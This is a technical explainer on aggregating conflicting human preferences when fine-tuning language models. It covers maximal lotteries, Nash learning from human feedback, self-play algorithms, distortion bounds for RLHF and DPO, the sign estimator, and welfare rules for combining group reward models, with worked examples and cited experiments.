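A reward model gives each answer one score, and no set of scores can reproduce how the three departments choose between $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. A developer can avoid this problem by working with the comparisons directly. The basic quantity is then the majority margin, one number for each pair of answers:

$$M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y).$$

A margin of 0.2 means that 60 per cent of people prefer $y$ and 40 per cent prefer $z$. Swapping the two answers changes the sign of the margin.

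If one answer has a positive margin over every other, it is the Condorcet winner and the choice is easy. In a cycle every answer loses to some other, so the rule assigns probabilities instead of naming one answer. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ for which

$$\sum_{y} p(y)\,M(y,z) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every answer } z.$$

In words, at least as many people on average prefer an answer drawn from the lottery to $z$ as prefer $z$ to it. No rival lottery can beat this one either, because the margin against a lottery is an average of the margins against the answers in it. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Kreweras, who introduced it in the 1960s, and to Fishburn, who developed it systematically.

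Such a lottery always exists, as a two-player game shows. The first player names an answer $y$ and the second names an answer $z$, neither seeing the other's choice, and the first receives $M(y,z)$ from the second. The game is zero-sum because one player gains exactly what the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every such game each player has a best guaranteed average result, provided that players may randomise. The rules here treat both players alike, so that result must be zero. Therefore some mixture of answers never loses on average, and this mixture is the maximal lottery. A computer can find it by linear programming.

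### A cycle and its lottery

Consider a population with three rankings.

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25% | a > b > c |
| 40% | b > c > a |
| 35% | c > a > b |

Answer a beats b by 60 to 40, b beats c by 65 to 35, and c beats a by 75 to 25. The margins are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The maximal lottery gives a 30 per cent of the time, b 50 per cent and c 20 per cent. Its average margin against each answer is:

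- against a: $0.5 \times (-0.2) + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0$
- against b: $0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.3) = 0$
- against c: $0.3 \times (-0.5) + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0$

No single answer beats this mixture, so no other mixture does either. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Answer c beats a by a large margin, so a rival would want to play c. Answer b gets half the probability because it is the only answer that beats c.

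Pooled training would rank c first, although the lottery chooses c least often, because the Borda scores are 0.55 for c, 0.53 for b and 0.43 for a. Most of c's Borda score comes from its large win over a.

In the three-department example, $X$ has a margin of 0.10 over both $Y$ and $Z$, so the rule picks $X$ with certainty. $Y$'s 85–15 win over $Z$, which put $Y$ first under pooled training, no longer matters, nor does the number of $Z$ answers the developer samples. Noise does not change the result here, because $X$ still wins 57 per cent of comparisons with $Y$ and 56 per cent with $Z$ at a choice sharpness of $\beta = 10$.

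The lottery also gets around Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that rank the alternatives themselves. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt about rules that rank lotteries over the alternatives. Under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, exactly one such rule satisfies unanimity and independence and treats all voters alike, and it ranks the maximal lottery first.

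### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can give too many possible answers for anyone to tabulate the margins between them. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to estimate them. The developer first trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because the model compares the answers directly, it can represent a cycle. Unlike a Borda score, its ideal output for a pair does not depend on which other answers the developer sampled. With limited data, its estimates will still be worse for answers unlike those in the data.

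The next step makes whole policies the players in the game:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big], \qquad \pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The solution $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that when both players use it, neither can gain by switching. Since $M = 2P - 1$, a policy that can assign any probabilities to the answers will reproduce the maximal lottery for each prompt. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves this equivalence, including when people are indifferent between two answers, as long as they choose at random when asked to pick one.

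As in RLHF, the developer usually adds a KL penalty, which here applies to both players:

$$P_\lambda(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Each player's best reply has the same exponential form as the RLHF solution, so the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)}{\lambda}\right).$$

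The answer's win rate against the policy's own answers replaces the fixed reward. In the example, if the starting model uses the three styles equally often, the tuned policy gives $X$ 52 per cent of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 99 per cent at $\lambda = 0.01$. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, they often differ less from one another than fitted reward scores do, so the same $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

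### Training a model against itself

Training two language models against each other takes a lot of memory and tends to be unstable. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that one model is enough, because the game is symmetric and two copies that start identical and follow the same update rule stay identical. The developer samples several answers from the current policy, has the preference model compare them, and rewards each answer with the share of comparisons it wins. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use this reward, which changes as the policy changes.

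Plain self-play can fail to converge. In the cycle above, a policy that mostly gives a will move towards c, which beats a, then towards b, and then back to a. The theorem in Swamy and colleagues guarantees only that the average of all the policies so far approaches the lottery. Using that average would require storing many past versions of a very large model.

Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm called Nash-MD (for "mirror descent") whose latest policy converges. In each round the policy competes against a blend of itself and the starting model:

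$$\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\lambda}\,\pi_0(y)^{\eta\lambda}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With suitably shrinking steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\lambda^2(T+1))$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this bound is still 0.8 after 1,000 rounds, so it promises little about short training runs. The proof also assumes that training can set every answer's probability separately, which a neural network cannot do. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses policies with shared parameters. It proves that the latest policy converges under plain self-play, but finds a possible source of instability, which it addresses by embedding self-play in a more stable procedure known as the proximal point method.

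### Experiments

In small experiments where researchers know the correct lottery, these algorithms find it. Swamy and colleagues combined three populations whose majorities formed a cycle over three options. Self-play came very close to the exact lottery for a range of population sizes, while training with a reward model typically settled on a single option. Their other tests used simulated robots. When they randomly flipped some preference labels, self-play did noticeably worse than the reward model on some tasks, probably because fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise.

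*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, which had to name a favourite colour. The training data were 2,048 simulated comparisons. For the five voters described earlier, three of whom like blue best, RLHF produced red almost every time and self-play produced blue. When green was removed, RLHF switched to blue and self-play still produced blue. When the preferences formed an even cycle, self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF always gave green. The researchers supplied the vote shares directly instead of training a preference model, so this experiment tests the rule more than the whole method.

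Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise texts and used another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. One version of Nash-MD, which gave the starting model a weight of one eighth in the blend, produced summaries that beat those from RLHF in 60 per cent of comparisons. Plain self-play beat RLHF in 49 per cent. The researchers caution that the comparison with RLHF is not fair, because RLHF relied on a different learned model of preference.

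The most detailed test of practical training is of direct Nash optimisation (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method from its published description and used it to train two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They divided about 64,000 prompts among three rounds. For each prompt, the current model wrote five answers and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a sixth, then rated all six from 0 to 6. The researchers paired answers rated at least 5 with answers rated at least two points lower, or at least one point lower when the small model had beaten GPT-4o. They trained on these pairs and some from earlier rounds, using the DPO loss.

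The evaluation used the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-4o, statistically corrected for answer length, and the average answer length in characters. GPT-4o was also the judge.

| Model | Llama: wins | Llama: length | Mistral: wins | Mistral: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 31.7% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| Fine-tuned on top-rated answers | 33.7% | 2,417 | 5.4% | 1,804 |
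| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% | 2,173 | 7.1% | 1,465 |
| DNO, three rounds | 45.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 7,506 |
| Larger model from the same family | 41.4% | 1,873 | 23.1% | 1,464 |

Two closer competitors, online DPO and another self-play method, scored below the untuned Llama model, but Tsai and colleagues had done little to tune these methods and draw no conclusions from the result. When larger open models replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the Llama model kept 62 per cent of its gain and the Mistral model 82 per cent.

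It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers and rated all of them. It also judged the tuned models' answers against its own, and language models tend to favour text like their own. The tuned models' answers also became much longer. In a separate set of runs, removing GPT-4o's answers from training reduced Llama's win rate from 43.9 to 37.0 per cent, about the same as DPO's. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

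The study also provides very little evidence about disagreement between people. A single rater scored every answer, so the pairs for any one prompt follow a consistent order and cannot form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test cyclic preferences and never evaluated the average of all rounds, the policy that the theory covers. Their results support repeated sampling and rating as a way to train a small model, but they don't show that a Nash method combines conflicting preferences better than RLHF.

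### Objections

Many people would find it odd for a model to answer the same contested question differently on different days. The lottery does this only when there is no Condorcet winner, and Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that it then mixes at least three answers, barring ties. Any fixed answer would also be hard to defend in those cases. In the worked cycle, whichever answer the developer fixed, at least 60 per cent of people would prefer one particular alternative. The lottery draws only from the Smith set, the smallest group of answers whose members each beat everything outside the group. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives the example of a request to summarise the French Revolution, where several good summaries might each beat all the weaker ones without any one of them beating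 the other good ones.

A model would have to randomise when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an answer that beats every other by majority. Liu and colleagues assume that each annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next answer at random, with better answers more likely to be drawn. With three annotators, the chance of a Condorcet winner is then roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so a hundred times as many answers make a winner about ten times less likely. If the number of answers stays fixed and the number of annotators grows instead, the same assumptions imply that the best answer will eventually beat every other. Majority cycles are therefore more plausible among thousands of similar phrasings than among three distinct styles.

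Liu and colleagues see the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the probabilities are not proportional to the sizes of the groups. In the worked cycle, the 35 per cent who like c best get it 20 per cent of the time, while the 25 per cent who like a best get it 30 per cent. Proportional lotteries, a separate family of rules, avoid this mismatch.

A minority fares worse when there is a Condorcet winner. In the example, the method gives all 45 users in D2 their least favourite style every time, although Swamy and colleagues argue that it never leaves a large part of the population consistently unhappy. A small change in membership can also reverse the outcome. If six users moved from D1 to D2 and adopted its tastes, $Y$ would beat $X$ by 51 to 49 and the policy would switch from always giving $X$ to always giving $Y$. The lottery changes smoothly with the population within a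 cycle, as Munos and colleagues say, but it can jump when one Condorcet winner replaces another. A KL penalty makes the jump smaller. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the same six users reduce the share of $X$ from 52 to 39 per cent. This does not protect minorities as such, since the penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model, whatever that model favours.

The rule also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose users in D2 valued $X$ at 0 and $Y$ at 1, instead of 0.3 and 0.6. Average utility would then be 0.67 for $Y$ and 0.49 for $X$, but the rule would still choose $X$ because the rankings would not change. Its defenders can attribute this to the comparisons, which contain no information about strength when they are noiseless. Halpern and colleagues report that when choices are noisy and anonymous, the lottery has essentially the smallest worst-case loss of average utility of any rule.

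Near-duplicates cause less trouble than they do for pooled training, but they can still matter. Exact copies are harmless because they only split the original's probability. Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate copies can change the lottery however close they are, because the lottery depends on the ratios between margins and not on their size. For example, suppose $X$ beats $Y$ by 50.1 to 49.9, so that $X$ gets all the probability. The developer then adds a paraphrase of $X$ that beats $X$ and loses to $Y$, both by that same margin. The three answers now form an even cycle, and $Y$ gets a third of the probability. A KL penalty largely removes this effect, because such small differences in win rate hardly change the exponential.

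Training also takes more computation. A preference model needs at least two answers for each prompt, whereas a reward model can score a single answer, and comparing five answers with one another takes ten comparisons. Tsai and colleagues saved effort by rating all six answers in one request, but tuning one small model still took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 graphics processors. Reusing the preference model might save some of this work over repeated rounds of training. Munos and colleagues argue that a developer can keep a preference model and extend it with new comparisons, whereas a reward model has to be relearned as the policy's answers change.

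## How much average satisfaction is lost when only comparisons are known

When the three departments choose without noise, pooled training favours $Y$ and majority comparison favours $X$. The average utility over the 100 users is 0.625 for $X$, 0.485 for $Y$ and 0.46 for $Z$, so $X$ gives 1.29 times as much as $Y$. A real developer sees only users' choices, so they cannot calculate these averages.

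### Equal votes, unequal averages

Even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which of two answers has the higher average utility. Suppose 100 users compare answers $A$ and $B$ with a choice sharpness of $\beta = 5$. Twenty of them get a utility of 1 from $A$ and 0 from $B$. The other 80 get 0 from $A$ and 0.1007 from $B$. A user in the small group picks $A$ 99 per cent of the time. A user in the large group has only a weak preference and picks $B$ 62 per cent of the time. Overall, each answer wins half the comparisons, although the average utility is 0.20 for $A$ and 0.08 for $B$.

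Swapping the labels gives a population in which 20 users love $B$ and 80 slightly prefer $A$. The comparisons again split evenly, but $B$ is now the better answer on average. A developer who sees only the 50–50 split cannot tell which population produced it.

The loss comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A utility difference of 0.1 raises the chance that a user picks the better answer from 50% to 62%, while a difference of 1 raises it only to 99%. If the curve were a straight line, an answer's lead in the comparisons would be proportional to its lead in average utility, and counting votes would be enough. Halpern and colleagues note that such indistinguishable populations exist for every nonlinear link between utility and choice.

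*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a case in which the loss in average satisfaction has no limit. Seventy per cent of users mildly prefer a new answer to the default and pick it 73 per cent of the time, while the other 30 per cent dislike it. Even if the second group never picked the new answer, it would win 51 per cent of all comparisons, so pooled training favours it however much that group dislikes it.

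They also work out whose preferences pooled training discounts when each user $i$ values answers by a weighted sum of features, with personal weights $\theta_i$. If the feature differences $\Delta$ between compared answers follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the fitted weights are proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[w_i\,\theta_i\big], \qquad w_i = \mathbb{E}_\Delta\big[\sigma'(\theta_i \cdot \Delta)\big].$$

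The derivative $\sigma'(t) = \sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$ is the variance of a user's choice, which is largest when the user is equally likely to choose either option. Pooled training therefore gives the most influence to users who are nearly indifferent and very little to users with strong preferences.

### Distortion and its bounds

Social choice theorists measure this kind of loss by distortion. Write $U(\pi)$ for the average utility that a policy $\pi$ gives the population. The distortion of a method $f$ is

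$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_{\pi} U(\pi)}{U(\pi_f)},$$

where $\pi_f$ is the policy that the method produces from unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users always get at least half of the best achievable average. The figure of 1.29 is the ratio for one population, and distortion is the largest ratio that any population can produce.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, brought this measure to fine-tuning. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same $\beta$. They also take one prompt at a time and let a method score each answer freely, which leaves out all errors of generalisation. Their central quantity is

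$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D(\beta)$. Nash learning, which trains a policy that no rival beats on average, matches this limit exactly. Pooled RLHF does worse. When the KL penalty is negligible, it gives the Borda winner, whose distortion is at most $D(\beta)^2$ and at least roughly $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. DPO has the same distortion because it produces the same policy under these assumptions. The table gives the bounds for three values of $\beta$.

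| $\beta$ | Best possible guarantee (Nash learning) | Pooled training, at least | Pooled training, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

A user who picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1 per cent of the time has $\beta \approx 4.6$. The best possible guarantee is then 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

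The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because consistent choices give less information about how strongly people feel. The older theory of distortion assumes noiseless votes. Under that assumption, the Borda count has infinite distortion, and the distortion of even the best randomised rule grows with the number of alternatives. With some noise, the bounds depend only on $\beta$.

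The lower bound extends the example of $A$ and $B$ by replacing $B$ with a large number of answers that the majority likes equally and only slightly, while $A$ remains the answer that a minority loves. Every pair then splits 50–50, so the data do not reveal which answer is $A$. For any method, there is some labelling of the answers under which it rarely picks $A$. With the numbers above, the ratio is 2.48, and it rises to $D(5) = 2.53$ as the majority's utility shrinks towards zero. If each user supplies several comparisons, an elaborate method might identify $A$ from patterns within one person's choices. Even then, the bound applies to any rule that gives little probability to an answer that loses to every other, including the Borda count and Nash learning.

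The proof of the upper bound replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Let $k = (\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$, the slope of the line that joins the curve's midpoint to its value at the largest possible difference. The curve's slope at the midpoint is $\tfrac14$, which is steeper. For differences in favour of $y$, the curve lies below the steep line, and for differences in favour of $z$, it lies below the shallow one. Averaging over users gives

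$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\Big(\tfrac14\,U(y) - k\,U(z)\Big).$$

Nash learning produces a policy $\pi_N$ that wins at least half its comparisons with any rival, including the policy $\pi^\star$ with the highest average utility. Putting these two policies into the inequality makes the left side at least zero, so

$$\frac{U(\pi^\star)}{U(\pi_N)} \le \frac{1}{4k} = D(\beta).$$

The proof for pooled training applies the inequality twice. The Borda winner may lose head to head against the best answer, so the proof compares each of them with an average sampled answer, and each comparison can introduce a factor of $D(\beta)$. Nobody has shown whether the true factor for the Borda count is closer to $\beta$ or to $\beta^2$.

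### When the policy must stay near the starting model

These figures for pooled training assume no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues also studied policies that must stay within a fixed KL divergence of that model, which they show is equivalent to a KL penalty of some weight. They compare each method with the best policy within the same limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of $D(\beta)$, while the distortion of pooled RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially in $\beta$.

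The construction has three kinds of answer, $a$, $b$ and $c$. At $\beta = 10$, nearly everyone gets a satisfaction of 1 from $c$, 0.1 from $a$ and 0 from $b$, but one user in 2,200 gets 1 from $b$ and 0 from the others. Almost every comparison in the data involves $c$. Because of these few users, $b$ beats $c$ in 5.0 of every 10,000 comparisons between them, while $a$ beats $c$ in only 3.5. The fitted reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$, even though $a$ would win 73 per cent of direct comparisons with $b$.

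This mistake does no harm if the policy can switch to $c$, which has the highest score. But suppose the starting model splits its answers between $a$ and $b$ and almost never gives $c$. The KL limit then prevents the policy from switching to $c$, leaving only $a$ and $b$. Because the reward model wrongly ranks $b$ above $a$, training selects $b$, whose average utility is 1/220 that of $a$.

Nash learning avoids this failure because it uses the direct comparison between $a$ and $b$, which $a$ wins. More generally, the Nash policy must at least tie with every policy within the KL limit in a head-to-head comparison, including the best one, so the same short proof applies for any starting model and any limit.

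The distortion of pooled training has no upper bound, whatever the value of $\beta$, when the developer does not draw the two answers in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues think this may be a problem for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between the answers of two anonymous language models. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so its pairs are not independent draws.

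The exponential result depends on an extreme mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and those the starting model gives. At $\beta = 10$, the proof sets the starting probability of $c$ below $e^{-44{,}000}$, although a less extreme value would also work. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), trace the exponential loss to this mismatch. They analyse RLHF with a cap on the fitted rewards and let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparisons and its probability under the starting model. In a representative range of KL penalties, distortion grows in proportion to $\beta B$, up to logarithmic factors. When the compared answers come from the starting model itself, distortion is of order $\beta$, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

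*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that user diversity alone does not usually make RLHF fail. In practice, this means developers should collect comparisons on answers from the model being tuned. Reusing an old dataset for a new model, or comparing answers written by a stronger one, introduces some mismatch between the compared answers and those of the model being tuned.

### Worst cases and real populations

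A distortion bound describes the worst-case population that fits the assumptions, and real populations may be very different. In the proof of the lower bound, the ratio approaches $D(\beta)$ only as the average utility of every answer, including the best, approaches zero, so the absolute loss is also very small. The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 1 to every utility in the three-department example would leave every choice unchanged, but the ratio between $X$ and $Y$ would fall from 1.29 to 1.09.

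The loss in that example is also much smaller than the bounds allow. Pooled training favours $Y$ only when $\beta$ is above about 13, where the upper bound is already 42. At lower values it favours $X$, and no average satisfaction is lost.

A sharper guarantee is available when people's tastes overlap. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider the average utility $V$ that users would get if each received their own favourite answer. They prove that a policy no fixed rival can beat gives an average of at least

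$$U(\pi^\star) - \big(D(\beta)-1\big)\big(V - U(\pi^\star)\big).$$

If one answer is nearly everybody's favourite, the last bracket is close to zero and so is the loss. For the three departments, $V$ is 0.76. At $\beta = 5$, this formula guarantees an average of at least 0.42, compared with 0.25 from the general bound. Nash learning picks $X$, which gives an average of 0.625.

There is little evidence from real preferences. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and measured the results on ratings they had held back. With Nash learning, the group that lost most could have had 1.28 times as much average satisfaction from its own best fixed choice. A method that serves different groups differently reduced this ratio to 1.08. Both losses are small, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the possible answers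 to a prompt.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers treated the four replies, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", as alternatives and inferred each political group's rewards from its answers. The Borda count put the third reply first, although it was only the second or third choice of every group. The fourth had the highest average reward, but a different winner does not by itself show that the loss is large. A modest change in how often each reply appeared in the comparisons also changed the Borda winner. The researchers selected this question to illustrate the problem, though they found similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

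### A different loss for the same data

Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no extra information from users. Their sign estimator looks for the scores that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2C-1)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big],$$

where $C$ is 1 if the user picked $y$ and 0 if the user picked $z$. The scores should agree with as many choices as possible, and the size of the gap between them no longer matters. If each answer can have any score and every pair is equally common, this amounts to Kemeny's voting rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. For the three departments it ranks $X$ above $Y$ above $Z$, the same order as the average utilities.

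Majority vote recovers the order of the average utilities whenever tastes are symmetric, meaning that each departure from the average taste is as common as the opposite departure. If two answers have the same average utility, then for every user who prefers the first by some amount, another prefers the second by the same amount, so the comparisons split evenly. Raising the average utility of one answer then gives it a majority. Pooled training can still get the order wrong under this assumption. Economists often make the stronger assumption that tastes follow a normal distribution.

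When utilities are weighted sums of $d$ features, the method's error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ with the number of comparisons $n$, while the error of the best earlier estimators of similar generality shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. With a million comparisons and 100 features, these expressions equal 0.01 and 0.87, ignoring constants.

Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated people, or "digital twins", calibrated to real users. They did not force the twins' tastes to be symmetric. The table compares the estimator with standard reward modelling. The first row gives the angle between the estimated feature weights and the population's true average weights, where 90 degrees would mean no relation.

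| | Standard reward model | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average | 63° | 41° |
| Disagreement with the population's preferences | 12% | 8% |

It also compared well with methods that track who made each choice. These gains are useful for a change of loss function, but they come from simulated users, and an angle of 41 degrees is still a large error.

Symmetry is a substantial assumption, and the sign estimator fails in the example that Aouad and colleagues use against pooled training. In that example, 70 per cent of users mildly prefer the new answer and 30 per cent hate it. The new answer has a narrow majority, so the sign estimator picks it, as pooled training does. The two methods always agree when there are only two answers.

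In an example from Shirali and colleagues, users of a summarising tool fall into three equal groups. The first values long summaries at 4, medium at 1 and short at 0. The second values short summaries at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries both average 1.33, while medium ones average 1. At $\beta = 1$, however, medium summaries win 50.3 per cent of comparisons against either alternative. Pooled training, the sign estimator and Nash learning would therefore all favour medium summaries, even though they have the lowest average value.

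### Asking more of each person

The other solution is to collect richer data. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify how tastes are distributed in the population if utilities have a suitable structure, such as weighted sums of known features. A developer could then maximise average satisfaction or any other measure of welfare. Asking people to pick the best of three answers identifies the distribution almost completely under similar conditions.

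Collecting several comparisons from each user helps only under certain conditions. Suppose the developer in the first example shows each user $A$ and $B$ twice. In either population, 31 per cent pick $A$ both times and 31 per cent pick $B$ both times, so the developer still cannot tell the populations apart. A third round makes this possible. If the minority loves $A$, 24 per cent of users pick $A$ every time and 19 per cent pick $B$ every time, and the figures are reversed if the minority loves $B$. This works only if users decide afresh each time, and someone who remembers an earlier choice may repeat it. Comparisons on different pairs avoid that problem, but they are useful only if a user's preference on one pair helps predict their preferences on others.

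Response times are easier to collect, since the labelling software can record them in the background. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that the time a person takes to choose can indicate how strong the preference is. Answers that are hard to read also slow people down, so the data will need some cleaning.

Shirali and colleagues use extra labels to correct DPO directly. For a given pair of answers, let $\Delta$ be the difference in reward for a random user. DPO treats the average of $\sigma(\Delta)$, which the data show, as if it were $\sigma$ of the average difference $\bar\Delta$. A Taylor expansion gives the main part of the error:

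$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

The last term depends on how much users differ, which cannot be estimated from anonymous single comparisons. Shirali and colleagues therefore pair each comparison with another from the same user, which is enough for an approximate correction to the DPO loss. The developer needs to know that two labels came from the same person, but not who that person was. The correction could not settle the example of $A$ and $B$, because the two populations have the same variance as well as the same win rates.

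They also studied direct training with much more data, where every type of user labels every pair. They found a loss that leads to the policy with the highest average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. If there were five types, each choosing independently and equally likely to prefer either response, that would discard 15 out of 16 comparisons on average. They proved that no loss that trains the policy directly can use the discarded data and still reach that policy. A developer who wants to use all the labels must first train and store a separate reward model for each type.

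## Combining separate group rewards by sum, product or minimum

A developer first sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward model to each group's comparisons, then trains a single policy on some combination of those rewards. Separate reward models let the developer decide openly how to weigh the groups.

Fitting a reward model to each group separately recovers information that pooling loses. Suppose D1's users choose with a sharpness of $\beta = 10$. A reward model fitted to their comparisons alone puts $X$ 5 points above $Y$, and $Y$ 1 point above $Z$. Both gaps are ten times the differences in utility. The developer learns that D1 cares five times as much about getting $X$ instead of $Y$ as about getting $Y$ instead of $Z$. As before, this works only if users' choices contain some noise.

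### Finding the groups

The easiest case is a dataset that already records each annotator's group, such as their department. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study this case and give a small example of why the labels matter. Half the population values answers A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so a pooled reward model scores all three answers the same and may settle on A or C by accident. With the labels, the developer can see that B gives both halves ½, while A and C each leave one half with nothing. (Alternating evenly between A and C would also give each half ½ on average, but in this part of their work Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that always answer a prompt in the same way.)

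Separate fitting also leaves less data for each reward model. If a reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features and each group supplies $n$ comparisons, the squared error of a separate fit is of order $d/n$. Zhong and colleagues reduce this by assuming that the weights of all $M$ groups lie in a common space with only $r$ dimensions. Every group's data then help to locate that space, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the squared error for each group is at most of order

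$$\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right).$$

The gain is large when many groups share a simple structure. The bound on the final policy's welfare loss from estimation error is of the same order whether the developer combines rewards by sum, product or minimum, so under these assumptions, scarce data is no reason to prefer one rule to another.

When the annotators' groups are unknown, an algorithm can try to infer them from the annotators' choices. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of expectation-maximisation. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model makes their choices, taken together, most probable. It then refits each model to its members' comparisons and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This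 requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, the algorithm had assigned everyone correctly after four rounds. But GPT-4 generated all the choices by following one of two contrasting instructions, and real people rarely divide into such distinct groups.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares clustering annotators with giving each one a personal reward model built on features learned from all of them. Personal models avoid grouping people with different preferences, but clusters make better use of scarce data. A cluster's reward is itself a pooled reward, so any opposed preferences within D1 would still combine roughly by Borda count.

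### Three measures of welfare

Let $U_g(\pi)$ be the average utility that group $g$ gets from policy $\pi$, and let $n_g$ be the group's share of users. The three standard objectives are

$$\text{sum: } \sum_g n_g\,U_g(\pi), \qquad \text{product: } \prod_g U_g(\pi)^{n_g}, \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_g U_g(\pi).$$

Maximising the sum gives utilitarian welfare, and maximising the minimum is the maximin rule. Economists call the product Nash welfare. It is the geometric mean of users' utilities, in which a very low value for one group drags down the whole score. All three belong to one family,

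$$W_\alpha(\pi) = \Big(\sum_g n_g\,U_g(\pi)^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha},$$

which gives the sum at $\alpha = 1$, approaches the product as $\alpha$ goes to 0, and approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity. Lower values of $\alpha$ express a stronger aversion to inequality.

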